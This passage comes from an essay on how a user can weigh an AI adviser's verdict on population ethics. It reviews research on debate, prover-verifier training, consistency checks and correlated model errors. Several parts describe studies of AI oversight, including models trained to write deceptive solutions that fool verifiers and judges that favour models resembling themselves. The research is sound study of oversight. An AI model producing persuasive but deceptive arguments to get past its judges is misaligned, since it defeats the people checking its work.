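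Both studies used models that are now far out of date, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer experiments gave similar results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 then either argued for one answer or argued both sides of a debate. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is still only slightly better than chance. When Claude argued for only one answer, accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 49%.

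People who felt sure after reading the arguments were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled people who judged alone with people who later discussed the debate in groups, and 61% of their answers after the debate were right. Among those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, the figure was 74%. If this held in philosophy, the user might give some weight to feeling sure. But these readers were judging facts, and some may have felt sure because they recalled something that fitted one side.

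From the second rung up, the escalating ladder relies on AI judges, and their results were worse. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts, after instructing some copies to start from a true belief and others from a false one. Judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for judges who alone held the wrong one. This pattern reversed when the panels contained different models, so a ladder would probably work better with a mixture of models as judges.

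Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge decide whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems are correct. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just noting them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, and Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether it applies where nobody can verify the answers.

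Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. So the user may get most of the value of a debate by asking a strong model for a single critique and checking it carefully. But a critique in philosophy is harder to check than a critique of a computer program. A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through what happens. The closest equivalent in population ethics is a counterexample, like the one in which the average view prefers adding one miserable person to adding 100 happy ones. The user can confirm the arithmetic, but not that the result is absurd enough to refute the view.

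Developers could also train AIs to write arguments that are easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It got better at the maths, but people who had 45 seconds to check each solution found its work harder to judge. The researchers then trained the model in two roles, both rewarded for solutions that a smaller model rated as correct. In one role the solutions had to be correct, and in the other they had to be incorrect. Throughout, the researchers kept retraining the smaller model to tell the two apart.

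After several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and faster. The deceptive solutions became harder for them to catch, although this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful version also solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. This method depends on knowing which solutions are wrong. To train an AI to write deceptive arguments about population ethics, so that a smaller model could learn to catch them, a developer would first have to decide which answer was false.

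### Whether the argument produced the answer

Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to defend a true claim with reasons other than the ones that convinced her. An expert often reaches a conclusion through concepts and instincts built up over years. To convince a layperson, she has to construct a different argument, in steps the layperson can follow. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably confident about far more than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

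An AI adviser might also write an argument for "yes" that had little to do with why it said "yes". Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, which a reader can check for correctness without knowing how the model produced it, from an explanation, which describes how the model reached its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A reader might want both, but a model can provide one without the other.

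Researchers can measure the gap by changing something that should be irrelevant and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people ask the population question in neutral words and the adviser says "yes" to 60 of them. Another 100 people first mention that they admire the total view, and it says "yes" to 90. The remark accounts for about 30 of those 90 answers. If none of the 90 arguments mentions the remark, about a third of them leave out something that decided the answer. The user can try a small version of this test by asking the question several times in new conversations, with and without a hint about what she would like to hear.

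An adviser that fails this test could still give a good argument. Parfit's argument is valid no matter who repeats it or why. The failure matters more when a premise's only support is that the adviser finds it plausible. If a passing remark can change what the adviser finds plausible, the user has little reason to share its view.

### Asking for the opposite argument

Carlsmith describes a highly capable AI that can predict that a person will give one answer if it presents a question one way and a different answer if it presents it another way. In that case the person's answer is evidence of how the AI presented the question and of little else. The user can test whether something like this is happening:

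1. Open two new conversations with the adviser's model, so that neither has any record of its earlier answer.
2. Ask one to make the best case for "yes" and the other to make the best case for "no", with the same instructions and the same word limit.
3. Remove anything that reveals which side the adviser originally took.
4. Give both arguments, in random order, to readers who don't know the adviser's answer, and ask how convincing each one is.

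The adviser's original argument isn't suitable for the comparison, because it was written as advice, and readers might respond to the difference in tone.

If the ratings are equal, the model can argue as well for the wrong answer as for the right one. The user would have found its case for "yes" just as impressive if the truth were "no", so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the quality of the prose is no evidence that the answer is right. The model could still be right, and the user may have other reasons to trust it, such as its record on other questions.

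She should expect a result close to this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. Among people who weren't confident to begin with, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False claims did relatively worse among people who were already confident of the truth, but a user who starts at 50% on the population question doesn't have that confidence to protect her. Arguing for the truth also helped human persuaders more than it helped the AI models.

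Unequal ratings are harder to interpret. "Yes" may have the better arguments, but readers may also have preferred it from the start, or the model may write better arguments for the side its training favours. The difference may also be due to chance, especially with few readers. If 100 people each choose the more convincing argument and 52 choose "yes", chance could easily produce that result from an even split, but it would be very unlikely to produce 70.

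To find out how much a real difference should change her confidence, she could run the same test on questions with known answers. Suppose the side most readers prefer turns out to be right 60% of the time. The ratio is then 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, which would raise her confidence from 50% to 60% if readers judged moral arguments as well as factual ones. Khan's and Kenton's teams both found that AIs were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, so the ratio may well be above 1 on some kinds of question.

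The same test would be useful on the first rung of the escalating ladder, with philosophers as the readers. If they gave equally skilful arguments for "yes" and "no" the same grade, they would be judging competence and ignoring the conclusion, as the scheme requires. But then the user could not learn from a high grade which conclusion was right. If they preferred one side, she would have to find out whether they were responding to something in the arguments or only to their own opinions.

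## Testing the adviser for contradictions

The user may be unable to tell whether the adviser's intuitions about populations are right, but she can find out whether its answers contradict each other. A consistency check tests whether several answers from one model can all be true together. To run one, she needs a rule that connects the answers.

### At least one answer must be wrong

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out a method for testing models whose answers people can't grade. The tester looks for questions related in a way that guarantees a certain relation between their true answers. If the model's answers don't have that relation, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win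 without getting through the group stage, so the second figure should have been at least as high as the first. The tester can see that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

Even very strong systems can fail consistency checks. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the score should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's scores for the original and the rotated or mirrored boards. The scores differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

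Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations before scoring a position reduced the contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that kept altering positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, although random sampling found more of the smallest.

These failures show that particular scores are wrong, but Leela is still a good guide to chess and plays it better than any human. Similarly, a contradiction on one question needn't discredit everything the adviser tells the user. A few checks chosen at random could easily miss the worst contradictions, and Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no failures doesn't show there are none.

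The language models tested are now long out of date. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of pairs, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail to a suspect but would have granted it to one with a worse criminal record.

### Comparing the three populations

For the population question, the rule is transitivity, the premise in Parfit's argument that rules out circular rankings. The user can apply it to A (10 billion people at welfare level 100), A+ (the same people plus 10 billion at 40) and B (20 billion at 75):

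1. Open a new conversation for each comparison (A with A+, A+ with B, and A with B), and describe only the two populations involved.
2. Allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or neither ranks above the other and they aren't equal.
3. Repeat each comparison with the two populations in the opposite order.
4. Repeat it again in other words, for example by asking which population is worse.
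5. Run every version several times.
6. Look for comparisons where the answer changes from one version to another, and then for a cycle among the answers that stay the same.

She needs separate conversations because a model that can see its earlier answers can make its later ones consistent with them. Running each of the three comparisons five times in every combination of two orders and two wordings takes 60 short conversations, which a simple program can run for her.

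The repetitions matter because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. It answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, and most of the other replies avoided a clear answer. A second model, o1-mini, answered "yes" 99.2% of the time. From one conversation, the researchers would have learned a lot about o1-mini's view but very little about GPT-4o's.

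The most likely cycle consists of three claims that many people find attractive: A+ is not worse than A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. An adviser that gives all three answers contradicts itself even if it calls A and A+ equally good or impossible to rank, because the other two answers imply that A is better than A+.

Comparing three populations in pairs is an easy test to pass. If the adviser always picks one population as better, there are eight possible sets of answers, and only two are cycles, so an adviser that chose by coin toss would pass 75% of the time. It would pass 37.5% of the time with four populations and about once in 400 attempts with seven. The user can get more populations by repeating Parfit's steps.

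### How steady current models are

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran a similar test on five models, comparing seven kinds of moral wrong, such as disloyalty, instead of populations. They showed each model pairs of short stories and asked which described the worse wrong. They used six groups of stories and two orders of presentation, which produced 12 sets of answers per model, or 60 in all.

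In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's leanings on every pair fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs. That is far more than random leanings would produce. But only 8 sets had a ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time on every pair. Reversing the order of the two stories also changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of stories, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

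The models may do better in ordinary use. Wasson and colleagues switched off their reasoning and measured their preferences from the probabilities of the first word of each answer. A model that reasons before it answers might be more consistent.

They also found that averaging can hide the problem. Averaging all of each model's answers gave four of the five models a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For at least three of them, that ranking matched none of the 12 sets of answers it came from. The user should therefore look at the results of each version of the test separately before combining them.

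The wording of a question can matter as much as the order. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models for advice on realistic moral dilemmas and compared the answers with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. In further studies, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers traced these biases to the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar lean towards "no" on questions outside moral dilemmas, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

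It is hard to tell what influences a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, because the verdict, the word and the word's position all change together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models and 20 moral dilemmas. The trials varied whether the question asked if the model approved or if it opposed, which option came first, and whether the options were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B.

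Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning off had the largest bias on the ordinary test, 0.91 out of a possible 1. Nearly all of it was a pull towards the word "no" and towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored 0.08 on the same test, which would rank it among the least biased models. But the test missed Luna's largest bias. When Huang used neutral labels, he found a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whichever way he phrased the question.

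That kind of bias matters here because the adviser answered "yes". The user should also ask whether a smaller, happier population is always at least as good as a larger one with lower welfare. If the adviser says "yes" again, it has contradicted itself.

She can avoid part of the problem by not asking for a "yes" or "no". Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and used a second model to record which side they had taken. Recording models from two families agreed 99.3% of the time, and the recorded decisions mostly matched the ratings the models gave each option (a typical correlation of 0.87). The labels on the cases can matter too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could change with edits as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

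Every kind of bias was small in Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting. But Huang found no general improvement in newer models, and asking for more reasoning changed the biases without reliably removing them.

### Philosophers change their answers too

The adviser should be compared with real human experts, who sometimes waver. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order of a set of moral cases changed professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. In their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to test whether expertise or careful thought would remove the effect.

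Participants rated versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for diverting the trolley with a switch was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the trolley's path. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when the switch case came first, compared with 56% when it came second. Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but the order affected their ratings just as much.

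Wording had a larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people if nothing is done, and participants choose between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one with a one in four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the programmes were described in terms of deaths, and 32% did when the same outcomes were described in terms of lives saved. For other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider whether people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the switch reasonable. But then the wording should have affected answers to the second scenario people saw as strongly as answers to the first, and it didn't.

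Researchers couldn't reproduce one result from 2012, in which the order of the cases changed which general principles philosophers accepted. The effect of order on their judgements about the cases has held up better. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed it.

So an adviser that changes its answer when the order changes may be no worse than an ethics professor. But its inconsistency is much easier to detect than a professor's, because the user can ask a model the same question 60 times without earlier attempts affecting its answers.

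### What passing and failing are worth

Suppose an adviser with the right answer passes the whole test 95% of the time and an adviser with the wrong answer passes 80% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19, which raises a user's confidence in the answer from 50% to about 54%. A failure has a ratio of 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25, which lowers her confidence from 50% to 20%.

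Wrong advisers pass so often because a mistaken view can be coherent. The total view ranks B first, and the average view ranks A first. At least one of these views is wrong about A and B, but neither can produce a cycle, because any method that ranks populations by a numerical score is transitive. A method that prefers more people, however miserable they are, is also transitive. An adviser that applied it faithfully would answer "yes" and pass every round.

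For the same reason, running more rounds helps less than it seems. Suppose that 60% of wrong advisers hold a coherent mistaken view and always pass, and that the other 40% are muddled and pass each round half the time. Wrong advisers as a group would then pass a single round 80% of the time. Ten rounds would expose nearly all the muddled ones but none of the coherent ones, so about 60% of wrong advisers would still pass. Even if right advisers never failed, they would be only about 1.67 times (1 ÷ 0.6) as likely to pass as wrong ones. A user who started out 50% confident that her adviser was right could not get above 62.5%, however many rounds she ran.

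Failing the test is evidence against an adviser only to the extent that wrong advisers fail more often than right ones. Wasson's results suggest that nearly all advisers would fail a very strict test. If 85% of right advisers and 95% of wrong ones failed, a failure would lower the user's confidence that the adviser is right from 50% to only about 47%.

If the adviser prefers whichever of A and B comes first, its "yes" came from the order. She should treat it as no answer and return to the confidence she had before she asked, since it gives her no reason to believe "no". If each answer stays the same in either order but the three answers form a cycle, she knows only that at least one is wrong, and the one about A and B may still be right.

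### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

The best evidence that consistency goes with accuracy comes from forecasting, where researchers can look up what happened. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions about events after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, and measured consistency by checking the forecasts against ten logical rules.

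Researchers measured how badly a forecaster broke a rule by calculating a gambler's guaranteed winnings from betting against its probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, someone who bets against both at those odds is certain to profit.

The most useful rule concerned conditional probabilities. If a candidate has a 50% chance of the nomination and a 40% chance of winning the election once nominated, the chance of both must be 20%. Forecasters that broke this rule more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. The rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% was a much weaker guide to accuracy. The correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that broke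 the rule more were, if anything, more accurate.

Across all ten rules, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. But models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same accuracy scores, so much of the link probably exists because more capable models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The conditional rule predicted accuracy clearly better than the exam did, though it was the best of ten rules tried on a small group of forecasters.

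Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to agree. This made the model more consistent on the rules they had adjusted for, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster can even satisfy three of the ten rules by answering 50% to everything. Consistency was therefore a sign of good forecasting in these models, and producing it directly didn't produce the accuracy. (Developers who train a model to be consistent face the same problem.)

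The user can't calculate a correlation like this for questions in population ethics, because nobody can score the answers. If two advisers are equally capable, she has little evidence that the more consistent one is more likely to answer these questions correctly.

### When the rule itself is in dispute

A contradiction proves a mistake only if the rule connecting the answers is true. Nobody disputes that a team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, but Larry Temkin has spent decades arguing that "better than" may not be transitive. He raised this doubt in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987), which discusses Parfit's argument about A, A+ and B.

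Temkin's best-known case against the rule is about pain. In *Rethinking the Good* (2014), he describes two questions he has put to thousands of people. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is whether a very long life would be better with two years of torture and 15 mosquito bites a month, or with no torture and 16 bites a month. He estimates that more than 95% of people prefer the shorter pain and the extra bite.

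The answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. Suppose we start with two years of torture and repeatedly replace the pain with a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long. By the first answer, each replacement makes things worse. After enough replacements, the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. By transitivity, the torture is better than the bites, which almost nobody believes.

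Temkin used to conclude that transitivity is false, but he now claims only that transitivity and the two answers can't all be right. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who has to drop one and can't bear to drop any. A defender of the total view would reject the second answer and accept that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture. Temkin calls this position "admirably consistent" but not plausible.

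He also explains how a cycle could contain no mistake. If each outcome's value depends only on the outcome itself, outcomes can be ranked like numbers and transitivity must hold. But the considerations that matter may depend on what an outcome is being compared with. When someone compares A+ with A, what matters most might be that the extra people harm nobody. When she compares B with A, it might be the 25 points of welfare that the original ten billion lose. If both are the right considerations for their own comparisons, the three rankings can form a circle without any of them being wrong.

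Broome and others reply that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Temkin answers that people also use the phrase for what there is most reason to rank higher, and that whether this is transitive depends on what goodness is like. He acknowledges that giving up transitivity would cause serious problems. Someone choosing among seven cars can compare them two at a time and discard each loser only if no loser could be better than the eventual winner. Someone with circular preferences can also be led to pay for a series of swaps, each of which she welcomes, and end up with what she started with and less money. *On Larry Temkin's Rethinking the Good* (2015) raises the worry that all moral reasoning would halt abruptly without transitivity.

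The user gave transitivity 90% when she weighed Parfit's premises, so she should allow that a cycle may not be an error. An adviser with a considered view like the one Temkin describes should give the same three rankings however the questions are ordered and worded, and should be able to explain which consideration matters in each comparison and why. If the cycle appears in some versions of the test but not in others, it is probably due to unstable answers.

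Her simplest check is to ask the adviser which of populations A and B is better, then swap their order and ask again. B can't be better than A while A is better than B, and Temkin agrees that it is irrational to believe both. The check doesn't depend on transitivity, so if the adviser's answer changes, she can discount it whatever she thinks of Temkin's argument.

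## Counting agreement between separately trained models

Asking one adviser the same question many times can show that its answer is stable. The user can also ask models from other companies the population question. Suppose she asks ten and they all answer "yes". If ten people had looked into a matter separately and reached the same answer, she would take it seriously. Whether she should take the models' answer as seriously depends on how they came to agree.

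### Rival builders and converging models

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagines that the left and the right, or rival countries, each train an AI to predict events accurately. Each side then uses interpretability techniques to examine its model's inner workings and find out what the model treats as true. He expects the AIs "will all give the same answer", and that people who can't follow the evidence could rely on this agreement as they rely on agreement among geologists. He adds that other people will build deceptive systems and claim that these also seek the truth, and that a bystander may be unable to tell the difference.

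Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when their builders are rivals, because the models are then biased in opposite directions. Suppose one party wants a claim to be true, and its models assert the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. A rival party's model asserts it 70% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Assuming the models' mistakes are otherwise independent, if two of the first party's models assert the claim, the likelihood ratio is (0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6), or 2.25. If one model from each party asserts it, the ratio is (0.9 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1), or 10.5.

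Shulman mostly has politically charged factual disputes in mind. No obvious camps are building models with opposite slants on population ethics, so the ten companies' models may all lean the same way.

In the second version of the proposal, which doesn't need rivals, Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs to grade the next generation on the escalating ladder, and trusting the results on subjects where the models converge. The argument is that we should expect the models to converge if they were getting at the truth. That is plausible, but to work out the likelihood ratio, the user also needs to know how often models would converge on a wrong answer.

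### What independent voices would be worth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time in a group of 11 and 2% in a group of 101. Nobody knows whether an AI adviser is more likely to be right than wrong when it answers the population question.

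Independence means that one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another voter's mistake on it any more likely. Goldman's guru and his disciples fail this condition completely, and AI models fail it in part. To see how much this matters, let n be the number of models and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the average correlation between two models' errors. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, the models go wrong on exactly the same questions. Then:

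effective number of voices = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The formula is based on how much vote totals vary from question to question. When voters' errors are correlated, the variance of their total is 1 + (n − 1) × ρ times what it would be for independent voters. Dividing the number of voters by this factor gives the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the factor to work on voting by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. Ten models with a ρ of 0.6 count as 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6 independent voters. The effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so even a million such models would count as fewer than 1.7.

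Suppose each of the ten models has a 60% chance of being right about populations, which is an invented figure. A single "yes" then multiplies the user's odds by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, which takes her from 50% to 60%. Ten independent ones would multiply her odds by 1.5 ten times. A rough way to allow for shared errors is to multiply only as many times as there are effective voices:

| Average correlation of errors (ρ) | Ten models count as | Confidence after ten "yes" answers |
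|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 voices | 98% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 voices | 81% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 voices | 71% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 voices | 65% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 voices | 62% |

Averaging the answers of more models can't remove a bias that all the models share. If every bathroom scale in a shop reads two kilograms too heavy, the average of a thousand readings is still two kilograms too heavy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on Fermi estimates, rough calculations of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. If the biases of the 15 models had been independent, averaging their estimates would have made the bias about 3.9 times smaller. In the main comparison, it didn't shrink at all. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, so 30 estimates carried only as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

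The same could happen with the population question. If the text all ten models were trained on favours "yes" strongly enough, all ten will answer "yes" whether or not that is right, and their agreement will have a likelihood ratio of 1.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, using one set of answers from 71 models and another from 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first set and 42% of the time in the second. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

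Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Treating their answers as two independent opinions would have meant counting the same opinion twice.

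The overlap may grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a score that corrects for how often accurate models agree because they are both right. Two independent models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82% of them. If they agree on 91% instead, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, so a simplified version of the score would be 0.5.

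Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a value for ρ that fits the formula directly, unlike the two studies above. Nine models from seven companies each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority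 was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

Unanimity was still evidence that an answer was right. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and it was right on 290 of them, or 91%. Kohli's figures imply that unanimity was about 3.9 times as likely when the majority was right (290 of 720 pairs, or 40%) as when it was wrong (29 of 280, or 10%). If that ratio held for population ethics, it would raise the user's confidence in the answer from 50% to about 80%. The rough method behind the table would have predicted about 83% accuracy for these unanimous answers, so the table may be a little pessimistic.

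Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the errors of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time if they came from the same original model and 44% if they didn't.

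*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat more encouraging result: ten models that judged which of two responses was better were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between models that differed only in the randomness of their training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding a different model therefore provided more independent evidence than training the same one again.

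All these researchers needed an answer key to know which answers were errors. Nobody has one for population ethics, so the user has to assume a value for ρ. We can't tell from the existing studies whether the right value for philosophy is higher or lower than the measured ones. It could be higher because training on answerable questions corrects some mistakes that models would otherwise share, and nothing comparable corrects a shared mistake about the total view. It could be lower if developers' training choices push models towards different views when there is no standard answer to learn.

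### How models answer the philosophers' survey

Agreement on uncheckable questions is easier to measure than error. In 2020, the PhilPapers Survey collected the positions of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions in ethics, metaphysics, the philosophy of mind and other fields. They disagreed widely, but their answers to different questions were correlated. For example, philosophers who believe that everything is physical also tend to be atheists.

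David Freeborn, a professor at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the survey to several leading AI models. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that they "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". This surprised him, since companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models also differed from the philosophers on some questions. For example, they preferred vegetarianism or veganism to eating meat. Their views tended to match those of "Bayesian rationalists" and "effective altruists", two overlapping movements whose members write a lot online.

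The models might agree because they have followed the arguments further than most philosophers have. Freeborn says their stances may come from training data and from system prompts, the instructions that companies give a model before a conversation starts. He also warns against calling the stances beliefs, because models often play a role and may change position under pressure from the user.

Many effective altruists are sympathetic to the total view. Models trained on their writing would therefore probably answer "yes" to the population question even if "yes" were wrong. The same doubt arose about models that take one box in Newcomb's problem.

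In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialisms and where they had trained, and asked the models to answer the survey as each person would. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the answers the models gave for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the real variation, and GPT-5.1 was furthest from it. One cause was that the models overestimated how much specialists in the same field agree.

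The comparison is imperfect because the philosophers left 81% of the questions blank and the models left far fewer. It also doesn't reveal the models' own views. But it gives the user a reason to be careful if the adviser defends its "yes" by saying that most specialists accept it.

### Agreement that comes from copying

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a different result. The researchers had a model play physicists and philosophers of science and rate 30 statements about whether scientific theories describe the world as it really is. They told the model little more than each simulated person's discipline and career stage, yet its average ratings closely resembled those of real physicists and philosophers of science. The model could reproduce a profession's opinions without being given any of the arguments behind them.

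If a model can do this, its agreement with majority opinion may be copying. Suppose that 70% of the writers on a question hold a certain view and that each of ten models has learned to give the most common answer. All ten will give that answer, and the user will learn only what most writers think, which she could have found in a survey. Kohli's study has the same weakness because it defined the right answer as the one most people gave, so a model that copied the majority perfectly would have scored 100%.

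When models agree with each other against the majority, they can't simply be copying the majority view, so their preference for vegetarianism is more interesting than any view they share with most philosophers. It could still come from a vocal minority, or from the tastes of the people who graded the models' answers during training. The user can find out whether the models depart from common opinion, but learning why is much harder.

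### What would make agreement more telling

Some changes would make shared mistakes less likely. A few are available to the user now.

| Condition | Source of false agreement that it reduces | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| Models commit to answers before seeing each other's | One model persuading the others | Yes, with separate conversations and web search switched off |
| Different training texts | The same books and websites | Mostly no, since leading models learn from much of the same public writing |
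| Different epistemic rules | One way of reasoning that all the models use | Only as instructions in a prompt |
| Different graders in training | The tastes of one group of graders | In part, since companies train their models separately |
| Conclusions absent from the training text | Repeating what someone has written | Not for the population question, but possible for a new case |

Having models answer separately is the easiest condition to arrange, and it matters because Carro and colleagues found that copies of one model could talk each other out of correct answers. But Kohli's nine models answered separately, and their errors still overlapped heavily. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, and changes in wording barely affected it. Instructing models to follow different epistemic rules might reduce the overlap more than rewording a question does,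 though it would leave their training unchanged. Developers don't seem to have run the contest Bentham's Bulldog describes, between models trained separately on different sets of rules.

Different graders are important because AI models tend to favour answers like their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models and found that every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. On the escalating ladder, this favouritism could make the models more alike with every step. Ladders that started with similar graders might then converge without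 getting closer to the truth.

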